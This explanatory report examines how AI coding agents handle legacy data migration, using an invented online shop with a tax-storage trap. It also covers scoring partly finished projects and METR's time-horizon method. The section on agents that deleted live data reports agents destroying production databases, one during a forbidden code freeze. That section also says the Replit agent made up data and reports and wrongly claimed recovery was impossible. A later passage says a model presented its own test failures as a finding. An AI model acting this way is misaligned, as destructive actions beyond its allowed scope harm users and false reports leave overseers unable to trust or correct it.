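In the invented shop, the agent passes none of the ten data migration tests. A script can copy a million old records in minutes, but even a perfect copy can leave the new shop with wrong data.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an agent on a whole legacy data migration, from surveying the old records to switching to the new system. The reasons for expecting agents to find this hard therefore come mostly from reasoning about the steps involved, with some support from tests of related tasks.

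### An exact copy with the wrong revenue

Suppose the shop sells a single product, and customers have always paid 120 for it, including 20% tax. The old program originally stored the full 120 with each order. After an update, it stored 100 and added the tax at checkout. The database now contains 400,000 older orders at 120 and 600,000 newer ones at 100. The new program is written for stored prices that all exclude tax.

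An agent that copies the orders exactly will pass the usual checks, because both databases will contain a million orders and their checksums will match. (A checksum is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data does.) But the new shop will calculate its net revenue (income without tax) as 400,000 × 120 + 600,000 × 100, or 108 million, when the true figure is 100 million. If a customer returns an older order, the new shop will add 20% tax to the 120 and refund 144 instead of 120.

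Four possible scripts give four different totals:

| What the script does to the stored prices | Orders in the new shop | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Copies them all | 1,000,000 | 108.0 million |
| Divides the older ones by 1.2 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 million |
| Divides all of them by 1.2 | 1,000,000 | 90.0 million |
| Divides the older ones by 1.2 twice | 1,000,000 | 93.3 million |

Counting orders can't distinguish these scripts. Comparing the sum of the price column in the two databases is misleading, because only the faulty copy matches the old total of 108 million.

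### Profiling and mapping

A migration usually starts with profiling, a survey of what the old records contain. An agent can do this quickly by itself. It can count the orders, list the empty fields, and notice that the price drops from 120 to 100 on a particular date.

An agent can't tell from the prices alone whether the drop was a price cut or the removal of tax, because either would have left the same numbers. The card payments would show which it was. If customers paid 120 both before and after the date, the newer prices must leave out the tax. If the payment records are gone, or the agent doesn't think to check them, someone at the company has to remember the update.

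The next step is mapping, or deciding where each old field goes in the new database. Both shops have a field called `price` that holds a number, so the mapping looks obvious and the database accepts it. *Specification-Driven Data Architecture Reconstruction* (2026) makes the general point that such a direct mapping can keep the data types compatible but lose the data's meaning.

An agent moving old data can, and needs to, check that every old field has a destination. In *AptMQL-Bench*, Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026) used coding agents to move 21 public databases from SQLite, which stores data in tables, to MongoDB, which stores it in nested documents. When a collection of documents had many fields, the agents often left a few behind.

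An agent may also fill a gap with a guess. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent with strict rules against this. If the agent finds no valid new value for an old one, it leaves the field empty, and it treats an empty old field as unknown. The shop could handle orders with an unclear tax status the same way, but only if the new database can record "unknown".

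### Transforming and loading

To convert the older prices, the agent might write:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET price = price / 1.2
WHERE order_date < '2019-04-01';
```

The agent can run this on a copy of the database and confirm that every price becomes 100. The date is easy to find when there is only one product. In a shop with thousands of products and frequent price changes, the agent would have to get each date from the payments, an old release note or a person.

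Some real prices also can't be stored without tax in whole cents and still give the original total. An older order at 9.99 becomes 8.325 without tax. Rounded to 8.33, it comes to 10.00 when the new shop adds the tax back, and rounded to 8.32, it comes to 9.98. Someone has to decide whether to store more decimal places or to store the tax separately.

The script is also dangerous to repeat. Programmers often process a large table in batches. If the work stops halfway and the agent restarts from the beginning, the script will divide some prices twice. Bun's agents could safely translate a file again because the Zig original was still there, whereas this script overwrites the original price. Writing the result to a new column would avoid the problem.

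Loading puts the converted records into the new database. The database gives the agent useful feedback by rejecting duplicate order numbers, text in number fields, and orders whose customer does not exist. The agent still has to decide what to do with rejected records. If some customers have deleted their accounts, dropping their orders would remove real revenue from the records, and data is commonly lost this way. Nguyen and colleagues also tried an older, purely mechanical method of converting the 21 databases. It failed completely on six and dropped up to 25.9% of the rows in others because those rows referred to missing records.

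Agents have been much better at loading data than at transforming it. *ELT-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks in which an agent must collect data from several sources, load it into a data warehouse (a database for analysis) and build new tables from it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded everything correctly in 37% of the tasks but got only 1% of the 203 new tables right. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness. The newer model loaded everything correctly in 96% of the tasks, but only 23% of its new tables were right, or 33% after the researchers corrected faults in the benchmark.

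They traced the causes of 660 wrong columns and attributed 442 to the agent. In 157 of these, the agent had combined tables in a way that lost valid rows or created false ones. Another 32 columns had descriptions with several reasonable readings. In one example, which is close to the shop's problem, "total amount" could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping.

For 30 columns, no reasonable query produced the answers the benchmark expected. Three data engineers then independently worked out the values from the task description and the source data. On average, two of them agreed on 58% of the columns, and on six columns all three got different results. Newer models probably make fewer of the agent's errors, but a better model can't determine what a column means if the description and the data leave it open.

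### Reconciling old and new

Reconciliation compares the two databases after loading, and agents and ordinary code can do it on a very large scale. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system that loads public biomedical data. A language model proposes how to structure the data, ordinary code checks and carries out the proposals, and a person decides what enters the database. Over 20 runs, the code caught every faulty first proposal. The system reconciled 45.1 million values and set aside or recorded all nine errors the researchers had planted. But the researchers knew which errors they had planted, and the people who design the shop's checks may never have heard of the tax change.

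Nguyen and colleagues had agents write pairs of queries, one for the old database and one for the new, that had to return the same result. An agent that misunderstood the shop's prices would write a pair that returns 120 from both databases, and the check would pass. The researchers also ran a script that flags any old value missing from the new database. This catches forgotten columns, but in the shop it would flag the missing 120s after a correct conversion and nothing after the faulty copy.

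With these checks and a reviewer who knew both kinds of database well, all 21 databases moved without data loss. The reviewer estimated spending about 27 minutes on each of the 11 databases with published times. This is the closest published test of agents moving existing data, and its result is encouraging, but it measured only whether the data survived the move. No business depended on the new databases to interpret the data correctly.

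Comparing what the two programs calculate would help the shop more. If the old revenue report contains code for the older orders, it gives 100 million and the new one gives 108 million. An agent can run both reports and notice the difference, but it can't try every possible query. *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) tests migrated data with a set of representative queries and acknowledges that this does not prove all queries would give equal results. If the old report instead just adds up the price column, both reports give 108 million, and only an outside record, such as the card company's statements, would reveal the error.

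### Running both systems and switching over

Many organisations run the old and new systems side by side for a while. Each new order goes to both, and a script compares the results. An agent can investigate every difference and fix the new program. Someone also has to make sure that only one system charges the customer.

Comparing the two systems each night mainly tests new records. All new orders in the shop exclude tax, so the systems could agree every night while the 400,000 older orders remained wrong. A refund on an older order would expose the fault if a customer asked for one during the trial. An annual report would also expose it, but perhaps not for months.

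Before the switch, the agent can rehearse the whole procedure on a copy. On the day, it can confirm that the last orders have arrived and that customers can sign in. Krieger could throw away two complete runs of his port because nobody was using the results yet. But the agent can't make the shop's switch reversible, because once the new shop has taken orders, the old one is missing them, and going back means migrating them in the opposite direction. The shop would also have to ask customers to return any refunds of 144.

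### Why an agent gets so little feedback

Data migration clearly meets only one of the four conditions for routine work, since a million orders divide easily into independent units. The old code is an incomplete specification because it shows how the current program reads an order, which an earlier version may have written. As with the undocumented business rules, the explanation may no longer be in the source. A compiler can't detect a wrong price, because 120 is as valid a number as 100. A gap of 8 million in the revenue doesn't show which orders caused it.

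The agent may not see the real records, because they contain names, addresses and payment details that privacy law or company policy may keep from an outside model. It then works with a test fixture, a small set of invented records. A programmer who writes a fixture today will probably write orders in today's format, all without tax, so a script that copies every price will pass the test.

Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built 100 tasks for *DataClawEval* from companies' data-processing code. They had the programs but not the original test data, so a language model invented the input tables. A correct program and a faulty one can produce the same output from such tables. To prevent this, experts put errors into the correct programs, and the model revised the tables until the outputs differed. The shop could use the same method, but someone would have to think of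 the tax error first.

The agent could partly solve this by writing profiling queries that return only counts and totals, which an employee would run on the real database. The results would show the two prices without exposing any customer's data.

### What the other benchmarks tested

Most of the remaining evidence concerns data pipelines, which are programs that regularly collect and reshape data, or the code inside databases.

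Snowflake, which sells a data warehouse, published data-eng-bench in August 2026. The benchmark's 103 tasks share a simulated retail company's warehouse with 579 source tables, and the agent has to build or repair pipelines that follow rules for things like revenue and the value of stock. A task counts as solved only if all of its 10 to 50 checks pass. On average, Claude Opus 5 solved 73.8% of the tasks per attempt in Snowflake's harness and 69.6% in Claude Code. It solved 64.1% of the tasks on all three attempts in Snowflake's harness and 60.2% in Claude Code. Agents can therefore often apply complicated rules to data when the instructions define those rules, but a shop's owner may be unable to define them.

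Other scores vary widely. The best of the 16 models that Meng and colleagues tested scored 74.9 out of 100 in July, while *DAComp* (Lei et al., 2026) reports success rates below 20% on its data engineering tasks. The tasks, models and scoring differ, so the gap is weak evidence about progress.

Several studies test agents on moving the structure and internal code of a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), a system that combined fixed rules with a language model produced acceptable results for 91.9% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for the model alone and 14.2% for the rules alone. But most results were checked only by methods that never run the code. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) reports a success rate of about 85% for table definitions, but functions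 and procedures repeatedly failed when the agent had incomplete information about the new database. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) found that a program that simply copied the most similar known answer did better than every system with a language model. This suggests that the test items closely resembled earlier ones, which is a reason for caution about high scores on this kind of work.

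Much old business data belongs to programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, tried to preserve the business logic of legacy code in eight scenarios. Their best version averaged 23.8% with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduces a benchmark for translation between COBOL and Java, and *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compares a fixed workflow with one that the model controls. All three studies are about translating code, so an agent could do well on their tasks without moving the records that a COBOL program has accumulated.

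### Agents that deleted live data

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period in which changes were forbidden. The database belonged to an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with the agent. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin says the agent also invented reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. But Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and the rollback restored the data. The agent was wrong about both the contents of the database and the chance of recovery, which is a good reason to check a migration by querying the database instead of reading the agent's report.

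Similar accidents happened in 2026 with newer models:

- In February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website when it deleted the live database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains that he did not stop the agent because its plan looked logical.
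- In April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups on the same storage volume. It took nine seconds. The agent had guessed that its command would affect only a test system, according to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.
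- In July, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on a personal project's live database. The agent gave that database to Prisma's migration tool as a "shadow" copy, which the tool empties before each use. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relates from the developer's Reddit post that this reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared entirely because the project's migration files were out of date. Backups and other sources saved much of the data.

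None of these agents was carrying out a full legacy data migration, but such a migration requires the same access to live data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) notes that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered through a layer that the agent could not reach. Amazon's support staff had a copy of the DataTalks.Club database, and PocketOS's hosting provider later recovered the data from its own backups.

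Kaya and colleagues also measured how much a database can undo by itself, using scripts rather than an AI model to apply typical mistakes to four common databases. Without a prepared backup, 17 of 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL and 18 of 21 on MySQL permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each database's documentation recommends, no protected records were lost. The test was easier than a real migration because nobody had made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. If the shop discovered its tax error after a week of trading, restoring the old backup would also remove that week's orders unless the shop had logged them.

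### How people fail: the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking broke down almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that fined the bank, states in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the data migration itself succeeded. The failures came from the new platform's configuration, capacity and code. The case therefore shows how hard it is to test a new system fully and then switch to it in one step, rather than how people misread old records.

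The regulator's findings match two of the difficulties in the invented shop. First, the test environment was distinctly different from the real one. TSB ran two data centres together so that either could cover for the other, and it had planned to test both. In the weeks before the move, it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one. Configuration errors across the two centres later caused failures in the app and internet banking. Second, the move was largely irreversible, because TSB could not go back to its previous provider's system once the data had moved.

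TSB had extensive supervision. Its board considered a 972-page memo before approving the move, but nobody had escalated the decision to test only one data centre, because the IT department did not see it as a risk. The bank had also planned backwards from a target date, and when the project fell behind, it departed from its testing plans.

TSB did not return to normal until December 2018, and Finextra puts the cost of repairs and compensation at £366 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer about £82,000, because he assured the board that the supplier was ready without considering carefully enough whether to investigate further.

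## How to score a project that is mostly done

TSB's data reached the new system intact in April 2018, but online banking broke down almost immediately. Anyone scoring a project like that has to decide how much credit to give the finished parts when another part doesn't work. For the invented online shop, five defensible scoring methods give results from 0 to 98.7%.

### Five scores for one shop

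Each part of the shop has an estimate of human working time and a set of tests. Multiplying a part's hours by the share of its tests that pass gives a rough count of the hours of work the agent has done on it.

| Part of the shop | Human hours | Tests passed | Hours × share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and templates | 120 | 3,000 of 3,000 | 120 |
| Data access | 80 | 1,500 of 1,500 | 80 |
| Login and outside services | 60 | 380 of 400 | 57 |
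| Business logic | 80 | 54 of 90 | 48 |
| Data migration | 60 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Whole shop | 400 | 4,934 of 5,000 | 305 |

Suppose also that a programmer takes over the shop, and needs 130 hours to finish it and 50 hours to review the agent's work. The five scores are then:

| Score | Formula | The shop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | Tests passed ÷ all tests | 4,934 ÷ 5,000 | 98.7% |
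| Pass rate weighted by hours | Sum of (hours × share passed) ÷ all hours | 305 ÷ 400 | 76% |
| Finished parts | Hours in parts that pass every test ÷ all hours | 200 ÷ 400 | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 66 tests fail | 0 |
| Human time saved | (All hours − hours to finish − hours to review) ÷ all hours | (400 − 130 − 50) ÷ 400 | 55% |

The test pass rate and the hour-weighted rate are both weighted averages:

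Score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅)

Here *p* is the share of a part's tests that pass, and *w* is the weight of that part. Weighting by number of tests gives a score of 98.7%, and weighting by human hours gives 76%. The hours are estimates and may be as uncertain as those for gotree in MirrorCode.

Counting only finished parts gives no credit to a part that fails even one test. Login and outside services pass 95% of their tests but get no credit for their 60 hours. That is harsh if the 20 failures concern the wording of an email, but reasonable if they concern card payments. All-or-nothing scoring gives the whole shop no credit if even one test fails.

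Human time saved depends on the work that remains, regardless of the test results. Until someone has finished the shop, it is only an estimate. It can also be negative. If finishing and reviewing took 430 hours, the score would be −7.5%, and the company would have done better to start from scratch.

### Why test counts favour the routine parts

Routes and templates make up 30% of the shop's hours but 60% of its tests. Business logic and data migration together make up 35% of the hours and 2% of the tests. An agent that never started on either could pass 4,880 tests, or 97.6%, only about one percentage point less than the agent in the example.

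Tests of pages take much less work to produce than tests of rules, so more testing can make the score less informative. If the script recorded another 3,000 pages overnight and the new shop matched them all, the pass rate would rise to 99.2% with no change to the shop. If someone instead wrote ten good tests of refund rules that the agent had missed, the pass rate would fall to 98.5%, so a team whose manager watches the pass rate has little reason to write them.

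Weighting by hours removes this distortion between parts but leaves a similar one within each part. The agent gets credit for 48 hours of business logic because it passed 60% of the business logic tests. But those tests may cover the easy rules, and some rules have no test.

### Why the last part can cost more than its share

By the hour-weighted score, 95 hours of work remain. The programmer needs 130 hours to finish, plus the 50 for review. Suppose that the 130 hours divide like this:

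| Part | Hours left according to the tests | Hours the programmer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Login and outside services | 3 | 10 |
| Business logic | 32 | 60 |
| Data migration | 60 | 60 |

Data migration takes as much work as it would have from the start, because the agent produced nothing usable. Business logic takes nearly twice its share of the work. The 36 failed tests cover only the faults that someone thought to test for, so the programmer has to find the others by going through the old code rule by rule. Fixing them means first understanding code that the programmer didn't write. The login faults are small, but reproducing a failed card payment may require a test account with the card company, which takes as long to set up for one fault as for ten.

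Work on the last part can also require changes to finished ones. If the programmer discovers that some old prices can't be stored in whole cents without tax, the new database needs another column. The data access code then has to fill that column and the order pages have to use it, even though both had passed every test.

Reviewing takes time of its own because it covers all 400 hours' worth of work, including the parts with perfect scores. A programmer who knew exactly which code was faulty could skip most of the review, but test results don't identify all the faulty code, as Bun's 19 regressions showed.

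### When people grade the work themselves

The shop's numbers are invented, but several studies have compared automatic scores with human judgement of the same work, and the human judges consistently accepted less of it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests that the human author of each change had written, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work.

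Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke the project's rules on formatting or typing, and two had other code quality problems. One didn't do its main job correctly, which the human author's tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task.

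METR made the comparison partly to explain a surprising earlier experiment, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though models of the time could pass the tests on many such tasks. Both projects in the comparison have unusually strict standards, so an agent's code might need less repair elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also long out of date.

The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had better-qualified judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) The study concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without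 knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had untidy code, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

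Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that the project had once accepted, so a single yes-or-no verdict partly measures taste. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptance, so they mostly agreed that the work was nearly done and differed over the last details. METR also tried a more lenient rule, counting any change rated more than 80% of the way there, and the models' scores were still about half of their test scores.

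These results don't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a person usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. The tasks were also tiny compared with a port. The average human solution changed about 17 lines.

Epoch AI's studies of its own work used much newer models and longer tasks. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article. Graders used a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work has to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean the institute could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected every submission or sent it back.

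The 65% of requirements that the models met may be much less than 65% of the work, because they were probably the easier ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A rubric can give such a report most of the points even though the report's main conclusion is wrong.

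*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. When the work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

The two models differ by 17 points even though they are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. One possible reason is that GPT-6.2 Astra "stopped too soon on end-to-end builds", according to Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one team's impression, but stopping early would hurt a model more on long jobs than on the shorter tasks that make up most benchmarks.

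Automatic scores can still differ from human scores when the grader is an AI model. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, and human graders compare an agent's result with a paid professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the developers tried replacing the human graders with AI judges in 2026. The AI judges ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people had given it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was faulty. A grader had to open the 3D model in the proper software to notice the fault.

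### Failures that take minutes to repair

All-or-nothing scoring makes the opposite mistake of giving no credit to work that is nearly finished. Suppose the shop's agent had passed 4,999 tests and failed only one, which checks the date format in a confirmation email. It would still score 0, even though a programmer could fix the date in ten minutes and, with 50 hours of review, the company would save about 350 hours, or 87%. The same was probably true of gotree, which failed only one test.

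A single failed test can also take days to fix. If the one failure were in the test that compares revenue between the old and new databases, the programmer might have to investigate 400,000 old orders. Both versions of the shop pass 4,999 tests and score 0 under the strict rule, so the owner can't tell them apart by either score. Someone has to look at the failure and estimate how much work the repair will take.

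METR's 2025 figures allow a rough comparison on real tasks. All 15 submissions failed the strict standard, so the agent scored 0%. But METR estimated that a person could make each one acceptable in 42 minutes on average, against about 78 minutes to do the whole task by hand. On that estimate, the agent saved nearly half the time. The 11 submissions that failed the tests needed about 48 minutes each on average, calculated from the averages for all 15 and for the four that passed.

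The true saving was smaller, for two reasons. The estimate covers repairs but not the time a person needs to read the code and find its faults. METR's researchers also judged each submission by comparing it with the finished human version, which would not be available in real work. They call their estimates very rough.

Sometimes a correct solution fails because a test is too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen with tests from real projects, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified by having maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. But people had already screened that benchmark, so unfair tests may be more common elsewhere. The shop's 5,000 tests, many of them recorded automatically, would probably include a few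 unfair ones, and just one is enough to make the strict score 0 for every agent.

### Choosing a score

A drop-in library needs an all-or-nothing score because other people's programs may depend on any result it returns, which is also the reason for SWE Refactor Bench's strict rule. This score measures only whether people can use the library now. A maintainer deciding whether to keep working on a failed port also needs an estimate of how much work the repair would take.

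For an internal tool, human time saved is usually the more useful measure. The users are colleagues who can report a fault and go back to the old tool while someone fixes it, so a few errors do little harm. How much review the tool needs depends on what it does. A tool that searches old meeting notes may need almost none, while one that calculates salaries needs nearly as much review as the shop.

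Counting finished parts makes sense when the owner can replace the old system one part at a time. The shop's owner could open the new product pages to visitors while the old program still takes orders and payments, if both use the old database. The 200 hours of finished work would then be useful before anyone had solved the data migration. If the owner must switch everything at once, as TSB did, that work is useless until the rest is ready.

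The test pass rate works for tracking one project from day to day. Bun's team could tell from the falling number of failed test files that the port was progressing, because the tests stayed nearly the same. The pass rate is a poor way to compare two projects, because their tests may cover quite different things. The hour-weighted rate is better for comparing two agents on the same port, because an agent can't make up for missing refund rules by perfecting more pages.

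Forecasts of automation need different scores for different questions. Suppose an economist uses the shop example to predict how much work will remain for programmers. From a pass rate of 98.7%, the economist might predict about five hours out of 400, and from an all-or-nothing score of 0, all 400. The programmer in the example works 180 hours, and human time saved is the only one of the five scores that gives this number.

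The strict score is the right one for judging which jobs companies will hand over entirely, because if AI does 65% of a job, the company still has to employ someone who can do the rest. The Remote Labor Index uses a strict score, counting a project only if the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The highest success rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026, from an agent using Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% eight months earlier.

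Strict scores can hide an agent's progress until it meets the full standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November, 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 in October, although the two rounds may not have used identical tasks. Both models scored zero on the strict measure. Fable 5.1 had already met the standard on a simpler task, basic chart-making. It usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so Epoch AI removed the task from its tests and now partly automates that step.

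The share of requirements met and the share of tasks with every requirement met can be very far apart, even on the same work. The projects in AA-Briefcase would take a professional weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and data files to read. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Much of such a gap comes from multiplying probabilities. An agent that meets each of 20 requirements 85% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time.

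Published results often mix partial-credit and strict scores. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI cited a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a professional-work test that gives partial credit, and a pass rate more than twice Fable's on a legal test. On the legal test, a single material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Estimates of time horizons also use strict scores, counting each attempt as either a success or a failure.

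## How one failed part enters a time-horizon estimate

METR, which introduced the time horizon, counts each attempt as a success or a failure. A shop that lacks only its data migration therefore affects the estimate in the same way as a shop the agent never started. How much this distorts the estimate depends on whether the project counts as one task or several, and on whether agents fail by chance or keep failing at the same kind of work.

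### From human times to a curve

METR first assigns each task a length. It pays skilled programmers to attempt the task with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For two successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours, that is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis from October, METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

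The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR launches six runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check whether the agent in a suspicious run got a high score through a trick instead of doing the work, and correct the score if so.

Many tasks are graded only as pass or fail, but some produce a score on a continuous scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains how METR turns such a score into a pass or a fail. For HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, the agent must reach the score that the human programmers were aiming for. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours each, it must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

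METR therefore doesn't always require every check to pass. The shop's agent passed 98.7% of its tests, which would count as a success with a threshold of 98% but a failure with a threshold of 99%. METR also tried using the continuous scores directly and still found that OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend, though METR's tasks were far shorter than the shop project.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

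log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates *h* and *β* for each agent. The odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), which the formula sets equal to (*h* / *t*)^*β*. The odds are even when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls with task length. If *β* is 1, doubling the length halves the odds. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*), or a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1.

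METR fits *h* and *β* by finding the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Each run adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of its outcome. A failure adds 0.69 if the predicted success rate was 50%, but 6.9 if it was 99.9%. Because the second penalty is ten times as large, a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can shift the whole curve.

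In a March 2026 note, METR showed that better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

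A failed run on a very long task lowers the estimate very little, because the curve already predicts that the run will probably fail. With the slope that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated for Opus 4.6, the model has about a 10% chance of success on a 400-hour task such as the shop, though this is an extrapolation because METR has no task over 30 hours. A failed run would add about 0.11 to the penalty, and a successful one about 2.3. If a broken data migration made the run fail, its main effect would be to prevent a success that would have raised the estimate a lot.

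### The shop as one task or five

The shop's test results describe one attempt, but a time horizon depends on chances of success. Suppose the agent has the following invented chances of getting each part completely right, and success on one part doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

| Part of the shop | Human hours | Chance of success | Hours × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and templates | 120 | 0.98 | 117.6 |
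| Data access | 80 | 0.98 | 78.4 |
| Login and outside services | 60 | 0.90 | 54 |
| Business logic | 80 | 0.50 | 40 |
| Data migration | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| Whole shop | 400 | 0.13 | 308 |

The whole shop succeeds only if all five parts do, so its chance of success is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 13%. On average, though, the agent completes parts that account for 308 of the 400 human hours, or 77%.

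The 13% figure assumes that the parts fail independently. However, an agent that misses the old shop's change in how it stored tax could get both the refund rules and the old orders wrong. If failures coincided as much as possible, the agent would get the whole shop right in 30% of attempts, as often as it gets the hardest part right. If failures tended to occur in different attempts, it would get the whole shop right less than 13% of the time, and possibly never.

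If the port is treated as one 400-hour task, the fit uses only the number of successes in the six runs. If each run has a 13% chance of success, all six would fail 43% of the time. An agent can also complete more of the work and score worse. If a new model could never do the data migration but did everything else perfectly, it would complete 85% of the hours, up from 77%, but its success rate on the port would fall from 13% to zero.

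If the port is counted as five tasks, the same agent succeeds 73% of the time on average, on tasks that take 60 to 120 hours. Its success rate rises with length, from 60% on the two 60-hour parts to 98% on the 120-hour part. A fit to these five tasks alone would have the wrong slope, so the slope has to come from other tasks.

With *β* set to 1, the 50% horizon is about 60 hours if the shop is treated as a single task and about 214 hours if it is treated as five. With the flatter slope of 0.67 that Zhao estimated for GPT-5.2, the results are about 23 and 350 hours. The gap grows because a flatter curve needs a larger change in task length to reach 50% from either side. In METR's real data, the shop would be one project among more than 200 tasks and would move the estimate much less, but dividing it would still increase its influence. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the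 number of tasks in its family, so five related tasks together count 2.2 times as much as one.

METR says a task should be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

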